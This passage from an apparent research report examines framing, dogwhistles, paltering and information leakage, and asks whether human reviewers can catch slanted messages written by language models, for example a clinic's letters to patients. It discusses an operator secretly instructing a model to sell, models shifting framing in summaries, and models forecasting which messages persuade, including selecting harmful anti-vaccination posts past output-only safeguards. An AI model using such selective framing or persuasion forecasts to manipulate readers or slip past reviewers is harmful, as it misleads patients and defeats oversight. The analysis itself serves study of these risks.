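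Her clearest evidence is an experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley (2005), who asked 290 white Americans whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes. A random half heard "violent inner city criminals" instead. Respondents' racial attitudes were unrelated to their answers when the question said only "violent criminals". Adding "inner city" moved people who held negative stereotypes of black people towards prisons and people who rejected those stereotypes towards antipoverty programmes. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, average answers could have hidden much of the effect.

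People can also pass on a dogwhistle without meaning to, and Saul treats the result as an unintended effect of what they say. A language model that learned the phrase "inner city" from news reports could do the same without being instructed or rewarded to do so.

### The Horton advertisement

The best-known example is from the 1988 US presidential election. Willie Horton, a black man serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts, escaped while on a weekend pass and attacked a white couple in their home, raping the woman and stabbing the man. George H. W. Bush's campaign used the case against his opponent Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. A television advertisement criticised the pass scheme and showed Horton's photograph, but did not mention race. News programmes replayed it repeatedly, usually in stories about crime or negative campaigning.

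Dukakis had a substantial lead in the polls before the advertisement aired and lost it while the advertisement was running. Late in the campaign, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist. Many commentators dismissed the charge, but they discussed it, and Dukakis began to recover. As Saul says, these shifts in the polls don't prove that the advertisement or Jackson's charge caused anything.

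She puts more weight on *The Race Card* (2001), by the political scientist Tali Mendelberg. Using a national survey of 900 white voters, Mendelberg found that the link between racial resentment and support for Bush grew stronger as exposure to the Horton story increased, and weakened after Jackson spoke. Resentment itself did not rise. This fits the idea that the advertisement made an existing attitude matter more to how people voted, and that naming the racial content partly reversed this effect.

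The survey used the date of each interview to estimate how much of the story a person had seen. Mendelberg (1997), in *Executing Hortons*, had noted about a similar analysis that nobody knows which respondents saw what, and that other campaign events were happening at the same time. She therefore turned to experiments, beginning with 77 white students who watched a news segment about either Horton or pollution in Boston Harbor. In a later experiment, 251 white residents of two Michigan towns watched campaign news about welfare. Racial resentment strongly predicted policy views among those who saw a version with racial images but no mention of race, and did not predict them among those who saw a version that mentioned race openly.

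A much larger study, Huber and Lapinski's *The "Race Card" Revisited* (2006), did not find this difference. In two randomised experiments with more than 6,300 respondents, people tended to reject explicit racial appeals, but implicit appeals were no more effective than explicit ones at increasing the influence of racial resentment on their opinions.

Mendelberg, in *Racial Priming Revived* (2008), replied by listing 17 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, in which racial cues had racial effects. She also gave reasons why the large study might have missed them. Its advertisements were delivered through a web television service, and technical faults had kept 62% of first-wave participants from receiving any advertisement in an earlier study with the same procedure. Participants in the large study also answered questions about their racial attitudes just before seeing the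 advertisements, which could have brought race to mind in every group. Huber and Lapinski, in *Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication* (2008), called these concerns unfounded and said that the studies on Mendelberg's side had serious flaws.

Newer work contradicts Mendelberg's model. *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (2019) describes two survey experiments, one before Donald Trump's rise and one after his election, in which the model's predictions about appeals against black people always failed. *The "Racist Card"* (2026) reports that the model has failed other recent tests too. Scholars have mostly attributed these failures to a decline in egalitarian norms, but this paper proposes instead that accusations of racism are losing their political power. Saul had also written that since Trump she was no longer convinced that an openly racist dogwhistle would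 fail.

It still seems likely that a phrase or picture can activate an attitude without mentioning it, since experiments with different designs have found this. It is much less certain that naming the cue removes its effect, and that finding may have depended on what white Americans in the 1980s and 1990s were ashamed to endorse. A reviewer who spots a slant therefore can't assume that warning readers about it will undo its effect.

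### True statements that leave a false impression

*Paltering* is using only true statements to give someone a false belief, which a dogwhistle need not do. Todd Rogers, a behavioural scientist, told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that it has the same effect as lying but lets people feel less deceptive than liars. Suppose a patient asks a clinic whether its surgeons have much experience with her operation, and the clinic replies, "Our surgeons carried out more than 2,000 operations last year." If only three of those were the kind she needs, the clinic has paltered.

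*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studied this in two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. It distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which passively leaves something out. The clinic palters because, besides leaving out the number three, it actively offers the 2,000 to suggest a wrong answer. According to TIME, the experiments involved more than 1,750 participants, and in one study over half of a group of business executives admitted to paltering. The 2014 working paper of *Artful Paltering* found that paltering can help negotiators claim more of the value at stake, although it also has drawbacks for them. Rogers has said that outside observers often judge people who palter less harshly than people who lie outright. If reviewers do the same, they would penalise paltering less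 than lying even when both mislead the reader equally.

One of the five authors is Francesca Gino, and researchers have questioned the data in some of her other papers. Many Co-Authors, a project in which her co-authors record who collected the data for each study, has a page on this paper. The size of the effects is therefore better judged from replications, though the distinction between paltering and lying does not depend on their size.

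A reviewer can in principle catch paltering by asking what the patient will conclude from a sentence and checking whether that conclusion is true. This takes more work than checking the sentence itself, and the nurse would need to know how many of the 2,000 operations were relevant. The same method would not catch a slant in the original clinic letter, because it leaves the patient with no false belief.

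### When suspicion protects the reader

One objection is that readers know clinics want bookings and prosecutors want convictions, so they discount what they hear. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that such skepticism can lead speakers to disclose nearly everything when they must tell the truth but may leave things out. Suppose every clinic knows its own survival rate and can choose whether to publish it. The best clinic publishes. Patients then assume that any clinic that hasn't published has a lower rate, so the second-best publishes too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing.

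This works only if patients know that the clinic has the figure, know which way the clinic wants to steer them, and notice that the figure is missing. Patients may not know what the model has in their file, and if the letter comes from an insurer, they may misjudge which way the insurer wants to steer them. The original clinic letter has no missing fact for them to be suspicious about.

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example already discounts the prosecutor's evidence perfectly. She knows his motive and method, and her beliefs are correct on average, but she still convicts 300 innocent people. Her suspicion limits him to convictions in 60% of cases, and he could easily lose those. If she came to think that the test incriminates 4 in 7 innocent defendants, she would put the chance of guilt at 43% after an incriminating result and acquit everyone. A cautious prosecutor would settle for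 a test that incriminates 2 in 7, which would leave her 60% sure of guilt and give him convictions in half of all cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow also point out that even a little further evidence of her own would help her after an incriminating result.

The limit no longer holds for an individual prosecutor if the judge can't tell which rule he follows. Suppose the judge believes that 4 in 7 prosecutors use a perfect test and 3 in 7 use a worthless one that incriminates everybody. An incriminating result from an unknown prosecutor then makes guilt exactly 50% likely, by the same calculation as before, and the judge convicts. The average conviction rate is still 60%, but it is 30% for prosecutors who use the perfect test and 100% for those who use the worthless one. Readers who mostly receive fair letters are in a similar position when one operator secretly instructs its model to sell.

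Distrust can also hurt readers. Farrell and Gibbons show that when a speaker has no incentive to be honest, listeners do best to ignore him, so they miss anything true he says. A patient who ignores everything a clinic writes about surgery won't be swayed by its sales pitch, but she may turn down an operation that would save her life.

Readers also have little to discount when the effect of the words doesn't depend on a claim. The phrase "inner city" in a question about prisons, for example, gives listeners no claim to doubt. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms the people it reaches, this suggests they are not fully rational. The clinic's two sentences are a clearer example because they give the same information about the risk. A fully rational patient would respond to both the same way, unless she learned something from the clinic's choice between them.

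## Experiments on wording that leaves the facts unchanged

People often choose differently when they read the same facts in different words. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave university students short classroom questionnaires that asked them to imagine the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. The questionnaires described the same outcomes to one group as lives saved and to the other as deaths.

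| Group | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose certain | Chose gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die, so both groups had the same options. Changing the wording shifted the share who chose the certain programme by 50 percentage points.

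Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with *prospect theory*, their model of how people choose under risk. In this model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. As a rough illustration, if saving n lives has a value of √n, saving 200 for certain is worth about 14.1 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3, or about 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. If people count deaths instead, and n deaths have a value of −√n, 400 certain deaths have a value of −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths has a value of about −16.3, so the gamble looks better. The full theory also gives losses more weight than gains and adjusts the probabilities.

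Most choices of wording probably have an effect smaller than fifty points. The two programmes save the same number of lives on average, so a small influence could decide between them, and the choice had no real consequences. Readers can also take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the certain programme better in the first version than in the second.

### Survival and mortality figures

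The evidence closest to the clinic letter comes from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, in which McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. Everyone read a summary of the results of surgery and radiation therapy, then chose between them. Some summaries gave the chances of living and others gave the chances of dying. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when they read the chances of living.

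McNeil and colleagues also varied whether the summary named the two treatments, and whether it gave life expectancy or the cumulative probability of survival. Both changes affected choices, but they altered what people knew. Only switching between the probability of living and the probability of dying left the information the same.

The physicians in this experiment also found surgery more attractive in the survival wording, so such wording could affect how clinicians review a clinic's letters as well as the advice they give. Tversky and Kahneman also saw the reversal in the disease problem among physicians and university faculty. A reviewer who has the same reaction as the patient may simply think that the survival letter is well written.

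These choices were imaginary, so the clinic cannot use them to predict how many extra bookings it would get. But the direction of the effect is fairly secure. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe both the preference for treatments described in terms of survival and the reversal in the disease problem as robust.

### Kinds of framing and what a reviewer can notice

Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. The simplest use of such descriptions is *attribute framing*, in which a writer describes a property of one thing with either of two complementary figures. For example, shoppers prefer ground beef that is "75% lean" to beef that is "25% fat". The disease problem is an example of *risky-choice framing*, in which the wording describes both an option with a certain outcome and a gamble.

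*Emphasis framing* selects which true considerations to mention, so the versions contain different facts. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between emphasis and equivalence framing to research on political communication. The distinction matters because a reviewer can work out the alternative to an equivalent description from the text, but may not be able to do so for a selective one.

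| Kind of framing | An example for the clinic | What a reviewer can notice from the text alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute | "90 in 100 survive" or "10 in 100 die" | Which figure is there, and that the other is missing |
| Risky choice | Surgery and waiting, both in lives saved or both in lives lost | That both options use the same label |
| Grammatical | "Surgery is as safe as radiotherapy" or the reverse | Very little, since either sentence reads as a statement of equality |
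| Emphasis | The short hospital stay, but not the months of physiotherapy | Nothing about the physiotherapy, unless the reviewer already knows of it |

A checklist could deal with attribute framing by requiring both figures, but it could not list every consideration a writer might leave out, so emphasis framing calls for a reviewer who knows the operation. Some cases fall between these two kinds of framing. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as effective in half of all cases than when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally common strains. The reduction in risk is the same, but the second description adds a fact about how the vaccine achieves it.

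Evidence on whether ordinary readers notice one-sidedness is unclear. Khatiwada and colleagues had language models rewrite political news in a neutral or extreme tone and with balanced or one-sided framing, then asked roughly 45 people per version how biased and trustworthy it was. In their introduction, they write that tone made little difference and that framing did more to shape perceived bias. In their abstract, however, they emphasize tone more, reporting that extreme wording lowered trust and could make even balanced articles seem biased. A reviewer who relies on a general impression of bias might therefore react to strong language but approve a one-sided selection of facts written in a calm tone.

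### What a choice of words tells the reader

Tversky and Kahneman held that rational preferences should not change with the description. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this requirement is too strict. A patient who reads "90 in 100 survive" learns both the survival rate and that someone chose to put it that way. If people tend to choose that wording in particular circumstances, their choice is evidence of those circumstances. Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage*. On their view, a rational reader has to treat two descriptions alike only if she can infer nothing relevant from the choice between them.

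The argument needs one step of probability. Let C be some fact that matters to the decision, such as that this survival rate is better than usual. If speakers say "survive" more often when C is true than when it is false, then

P(C | the speaker says "survive") > P(C | the speaker says "die")

Suppose the patient thinks the clinic's rate is equally likely to be better or worse than usual, and that ordinary advisers use the survival figure 80% of the time when a rate is better than usual and 40% of the time when it is worse (invented figures). The rest of the time they use the death figure. She should then put the chance of a better-than-usual rate at 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%, after reading the survival figure, and at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, after reading the death figure. She has good reason to be keener on the operation in the first case, even though both letters give the same risk.

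Speakers seem to choose words in this way. In one experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, and others had a die with five black sides and one white side. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those with one black side reported the number of black results, compared with 36% of those with five black sides. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would expect.

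Listeners pick up on the pattern, apparently without trying. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour from one to the other and then hand over either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants who were asked for a half-empty cup more often handed over the one that had started full. Their answers to follow-up questions suggested that they did not know what the experiment was testing. In earlier written studies by McKenzie and Nelson, people describing medical treatments were more likely to quote the mortality rate when it was higher than normal, and listeners could infer from the wording that it was higher.

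This accounts for the direction of attribute-framing effects, but not necessarily their size. Sher and McKenzie are more cautious about the disease problem, and say there is too little evidence for a verdict. In a preliminary experiment, they told people the full outcomes of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. In another experiment, people told to persuade a listener to favour the certain programme were more likely to choose the "saved" wording than people arguing for the gamble.

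### A sentence that reads as a statement of equality

Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested the role of inference more directly. They started from the sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which affirms equality but makes boys the standard of comparison. In their first experiment, 597 American adults read a short report of evidence that the sexes perform equally well. The report compared girls to boys for half of the participants and boys to girls for the other half. Everyone then had to say which sex was naturally more skilled at mathematics and how confident they were.

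The report's wording made a large difference. Among people who did not later name the comparison as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after reading that girls were as good as boys, and 35% chose boys after reading that boys were as good as girls. Among the 71% who did name it, the figures were 51% and 29%. The question had no option for "neither", which probably made the answers look like firmer beliefs than they were. However, the results were similar when Holmes and colleagues weighted answers by confidence.

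Participants also took a test of how well they could infer a speaker's opinion from such sentences. It used two invented peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans, and journalists who personally believed one group was better. Participants who did well were more likely to follow the implication in the main experiment. This supports Sher and McKenzie, since a mere positive or negative association would not obviously have more effect on people who are good at inferring a speaker's opinion.

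The sentence also resembles the messages this report covers, because it can look fair to someone who rates it. In an earlier study by Chestnut and Markman, participants shifted towards the stereotype after reading such sentences but rated them as relatively egalitarian. Those raters were the readers themselves, not third parties. In other work, Holmes and colleagues found that people who named the sentence as an influence also judged it more biased than other people did, so whether a reviewer notices the bias could depend on who the reviewer is.

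### When the writer chooses the frame for its effect

If it is reasonable for readers to respond to framing, the clinic might seem to have a defence. The patient draws a sensible conclusion from its letter, so the clinic is not exploiting a flaw in her thinking.

But the conclusion is sensible only if the clinic chooses its words as ordinary advisers do. Suppose its model sends the survival figure to every frightened patient because this raises bookings. The choice of figure then has nothing to do with whether the rate is better than usual, so the correct estimate after reading it is still 50%. A patient who wrongly assumes the letter is ordinary advice will reason correctly from that assumption to 67%, and the clinic benefits from her mistake.

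The clinic is therefore still open to criticism under the leakage argument, but for a different reason. The older account faults it for bypassing the patient's judgment, while on Sher and McKenzie's account it comes close to paltering, because its true sentence suggests a comparison that it has given her no grounds to believe. She is right about the risk but may be wrong about how it compares with other risks, or about how strongly the clinic recommends the operation.

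An ordinary adviser's words still work when the patient knows the reason for them. If the adviser says, "I gave you the survival figure because it is unusually good," she can still infer that the rate is good, but she could not if she knew the clinic's real reason. The considerate doctor is in an awkward position, because choosing the figure out of kindness is also no evidence of how good the rate is, and the patient may think that it is.

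Leakage is unlikely to explain every effect of wording. A patient who knew that the clinic always quotes survival figures would learn nothing from that choice of wording. If the wording still influenced her, the cause would have to be something else, such as the emotional pull of the word "die".

### What makes framing weaker

If a frame works by suggesting a missing fact, supplying that fact should weaken the frame. Sher and McKenzie report an example from experiments on how people test hypotheses. Participants considered observations that matched the wording of a hypothesis to be stronger evidence than equally relevant ones that did not. This makes sense if people usually phrase hypotheses in terms of rare events, which are more informative. When the experimenters used familiar examples and reminded participants which events were rare, the effect of the wording almost disappeared. In the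 clinic, a similar remedy would be to add the operation's usual survival rate, which a reviewer could check.

Making a comparison explicit can also help. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices, one between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, although it is $10 better whatever happens. When the experimenters showed a new group of 86 people the combined outcomes of each pair, all of them chose the better one.

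Reviewing earlier research, Khatiwada and colleagues report that competing or balanced frames tend to weaken the effect of any single frame, and that the effect also depends on prior beliefs. One study they cite found that television coverage had more influence on viewers whose attitudes already matched its slant. Holmes and colleagues say that framing often backfires on people with strong views about the subject. In their own data, people who named the comparison as an influence resisted it only when it fitted an existing stereotype. When the comparison involved children from Wyoming and Montana, whom people do not stereotype in this way, those who named it were affected about as much as everyone else. Readers may therefore resist a slant less on an unfamiliar subject than on a familiar controversy.

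Expertise offers less protection than one might expect, as the physicians' answers suggest. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) collected 2,400 human judgments of true and false claims in different framings, including emotional ones and appeals to prestige or consensus. Framing affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted true ones. The effect on false claims appeared among people who said they knew the topic well, but not among those who said they didn't. However, the overall result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and people who feel familiar with a topic may not be experts in it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that people who knew more about AI were slightly less influenced by a politically biased model, but the link was weak. Knowing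 the field seems to help readers less than already knowing the specific fact they would otherwise infer from the wording.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people who saw a statement worded in favour of penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs initially reported more support for them than people who saw the opposite wording. The wording had no significant effect on how much people later changed their minds.

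### Framing that language models introduce

A model can change the framing of a text when it is only supposed to shorten it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. A fifth model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in about 22% of cases. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

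A later version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added a test on readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. That gap of 32 percentage points makes a purchase about 62% more likely, not "32% more likely" as the published abstract says. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

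These figures reflect changed facts as well as changed wording, because Alessa and colleagues deliberately chose summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. A reviewer with the original could have caught the error. Such summaries were also uncommon, making up only about 4% of the product-review summaries from the first four models. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points, the average increase over all summaries would be about 1.3 points, before counting the summaries that made good products sound ordinary. A peer reviewer also pointed out that the study had no human summarisers for comparison, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that it could not show whether people would do better.

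Summaries can also widen a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* compared scientific abstracts with 4,300 AI summaries and found the summaries twice as likely to contain generalised conclusions. For example, a summary might turn "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". The comparison covers only the texts, so it doesn't show whether readers came away with different beliefs.

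*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of framing without factual error. 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The summaries were either Wikipedia's or factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. The researchers asked GPT-4o to write some of its summaries as a historian and teacher, and others as someone with liberal or conservative opinions. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

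| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

A difference of 0.14 standard deviations would move a person from the median to about the 56th percentile, and 0.28 to about the 61st. The liberal framing shifted liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. An operator could therefore use accurate summaries to shift readers' opinions slightly, at least on average and immediately after reading.

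The evidence that GPT-4o did this without instructions is weaker. The difference was significant across all readers but not within the liberal, moderate or conservative groups, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect in those groups. Shu and colleagues did find that the model's default summaries leaned liberal for many similar events, even with a simpler request. But Wikipedia is only one possible baseline, and its own selection of facts could account for part of the gap. The AI summaries differed from Wikipedia in content as well as wording, which makes this a test of emphasis framing. A fact-checker reading the summaries line by line would have found each statement accurate, and would have needed a second account of the strike to see what the first had played down.

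## Who can predict what a message will do

A reviewer who cannot see why a writer chose a sentence could still try to predict its effect. The nurse could guess which of two letters would bring in more bookings, then check that one more closely. In the selection model, the writer's possible gain depends on r, the correlation between its forecasts and the true effects. Researchers have measured how well people and models forecast the effects of messages, though mostly with health campaigns, political messages and survey experiments rather than letters to patients.

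### Judging a message by how persuasive it seems

Health campaigns often ask members of the target audience, and sometimes experts, to rate how convincing draft messages are, then use the draft with the highest rating. Researchers call a draft's rating its *perceived effectiveness*. Its *actual effectiveness* is the change in attitudes, intentions or behaviour that it produces.

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages with data on both how persuasive people rated them and how effective they were. The message rated more persuasive was also more effective in 58% of pairs. That was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected by chance, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 66%.

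This hit rate can be turned into a rough value of r. If ratings and effects both follow bell curves, then

hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

so a hit rate of 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between the ratings of messages and their effects. Most of the raters in such tests belong to the intended audience, which should give them an advantage over a reviewer who has little in common with the reader.

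Joseph Cappella, another communication researcher, replied by defending perceived effectiveness as a valid measure of persuasiveness. The best-known evidence for this view is a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. Across 40 results, they found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. That figure includes a correction for measurement error, so the raw correlations were lower. They concluded that the judgments were valuable, but left open how biased the judgments were and whether perceived effectiveness causes attitude change.

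In 2019 O'Keefe argued that such correlations are irrelevant to choosing between two drafts, because they compare people and the choice requires comparing messages. The table applies one of his invented data sets to the clinic. Five patients read letter A and five others read letter B. Each patient rates how persuasive the letter is and then how favourable they feel towards the operation.

| | Rating of letter A | Attitude after A | Rating of letter B | Attitude after B |
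| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keenest patient | 90 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| Second | 80 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| Third | 70 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| Fourth | 60 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Least keen | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 65 | 65 | 70 |

Across the ten patients, the correlation between rating and attitude is 0.94. But letter A gets better ratings, while letter B leaves patients more favourable to surgery, so a clinic that trusted the ratings would pick the weaker letter. This could happen if people who already like the idea of surgery rate any letter about it highly and also feel favourable afterwards. O'Keefe made the same mistake in his 2018 review, and later quoted the passage as a particularly clear illustration of it.

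A correlation of 0.41 across people is therefore compatible with a hit rate of 58% across messages, and the hit rate is what matters to a reviewer. Ratings of persuasiveness could still be useful even if O'Keefe is right, because the correlation across messages could turn out to be high, but someone has to measure that correlation.

### Campaign professionals

Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues that tested whether people who work in politics can predict which messages persuade better than the public can. The researchers collected 172 messages that campaigners had used for or against 21 policies, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. To measure the messages' effects, they randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages on three issues or none,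 and then asked for their opinions. They also asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages would work.

Practitioners and the public both did little better than guessing when predicting messages' effects. The public overestimated how easily other people change their minds, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully more accurate, even though 91% of them said they were directly involved in developing messages. Neither experience nor expertise in an issue helped.

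The task may have been unusually hard. Professionals had already chosen these messages, so the weakest ideas had probably been dropped and the remaining differences may have been small. The measured effects were also uncertain. The experiment produced fewer than 400 answers per message (67,215 in total, including the control group), so even a perfect forecaster would not have matched the results exactly. But a reviewer of AI drafts would face much the same difficulty, because the drafts are likely to be competent versions of one message. Kalla advised campaigns to rely less on intuition and to test messages in survey experiments.

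### What a language model can forecast

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could forecast the results of such experiments. They gave the model a description of a hypothetical American, the text one group of participants had read, and the survey question that followed, and had it estimate how that person would answer. They repeated this for a representative range of people and for each version of the text, then subtracted one version's average answer from another's to get a predicted effect. In their working paper, the predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

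The final version appeared in Nature in 2026 and covers 469 effects from 70 experiments with 119,330 participants. It again found a strong correlation, with accuracy similar to pooled human forecasts. GPT-4 could have memorised some published results, but the correlation remained high for studies that were not public before its training data ended. Prominent models with downloadable weights also did well, so a clinic or campaign would not need a particular company's product.

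GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the Nature paper that the model's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Doubling every forecast doesn't change the correlation between forecasts and real effects. If three letters raise bookings by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model forecasts 2, 4 and 6, a writer who wants the most bookings will still choose the right letter. But a reviewer who wants to stop any letter that shifts bookings by 3 points or more would wrongly block the second one. The error therefore matters more to a reviewer enforcing a limit than to a writer choosing the strongest draft, although a reviewer who knew about it could halve the forecasts.

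A correlation across 70 different experiments can also overstate how well a forecaster compares wordings. People are easier to influence on some subjects than on others, and a model that captured only these differences would still achieve some correlation. A *megastudy*, an experiment that compares many treatments, usually for the same outcome, is a better guide to how well a forecaster can choose among drafts. GPT-4's correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

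In the Nature paper, Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley notes that a model might refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set. A safeguard that only examines what a model writes would miss this use.

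### Why a pooled forecast beats a lone reviewer

Matching the pooled forecast of many people is much harder than matching a typical person's forecast, because errors in different directions partly cancel when forecasts are averaged. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that crowds typically forecast events more accurately than individuals, and that the same holds for language models.

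Suppose that each person's forecasts have a correlation of ρ with the true effects, and that any two people's forecasts have a correlation of c with each other. If their forecasts vary equally widely, the average of n people's forecasts has a correlation with the truth of

ρ × √n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

With ρ = 0.4 and c = 0.25 (invented figures), the results are as follows.

| People in the pool | Correlation with the true effects | Better of two messages picked |
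| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 79% |

A model that predicts as well as the pool of 100 nurses would have about twice the correlation of a single nurse, and so about twice the gain in the selection model. Adding people helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If all the nurses had the same training and made the same guesses, c would be 1 and 100 of them would predict no better than one.

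Pooling may also partly explain why GPT-4 did better than the campaign professionals, who did poorly. The difference in tasks may explain the rest, since ranking messages about one policy is harder than predicting effects across dozens of subjects.

Experts' combined forecasts can be very accurate. In Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, 119 experts forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Their combined forecasts correlated at 0.87 with the real effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5. A clinic does not gather 119 experts to approve a letter, but it could give the nurse a model to consult. In a second experiment by Lippert and colleagues, participants who could consult a GPT-4 chatbot made better forecasts. In the Nature paper,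 combining the model's forecasts with human ones was also more accurate than using either alone. The writer therefore has the greatest advantage over a reviewer who works without help.

### Newer models

Later evidence suggests that this forecasting ability is not limited to GPT-4, which dates from 2023, or to one archive. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used preregistered studies whose results first became public in 2026. The models' training data ended before then, so they could not have memorised the results. The models forecast 889 effects from 39 papers.

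Half of the best model's forecasts that Vivalt could put on a common scale were within 0.054 standard deviations of the measured effect. The average error was larger, at 0.093, which suggests that a minority of forecasts missed badly. The forecasts were substantially better than always predicting no effect or predicting the average effect found in other papers.

An error of 0.054 standard deviations is small for many purposes but may be large for choosing between wordings. GPT-4o's default history summaries differed from Wikipedia's in their effect on readers by only 0.14. A model might make similar errors about two similar texts and still rank them correctly, but accuracy on economic treatments doesn't show that it would.

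Models are also improving at forecasting world events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best models trailed superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, by about a year of progress. If the trend continued, the gap would close in November 2026. Predicting events is a different skill from predicting how readers react, so this is only indirect evidence about whether models can predict a message's effects.

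Training a model on people's responses should help more directly. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. This improved the models' predictions, even for studies that were not in the training data. A clinic with a record of thousands of letters and bookings has the data to try something similar.

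### From the average to one reader

A forecast of an average effect gives little information about any particular person. Suppose a model correctly predicts that rewording a letter will raise bookings from 60 to 65 in every 100 patients, and that the new wording puts nobody off. Then 60 would have booked anyway, 35 will not book after either letter, and 5 will book because of the new wording, but the forecast does not identify which 5. Similarly, if half of a group receives a message that shifts average attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations, the message accounts for only about 1% of the variation in attitudes between people.

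A writer that sends everyone the same letter can raise bookings by using average effects alone, without knowing who the 5 are. To choose the survival figure for one patient and the death figure for another, it would have to predict how a sentence's effect differs between readers.

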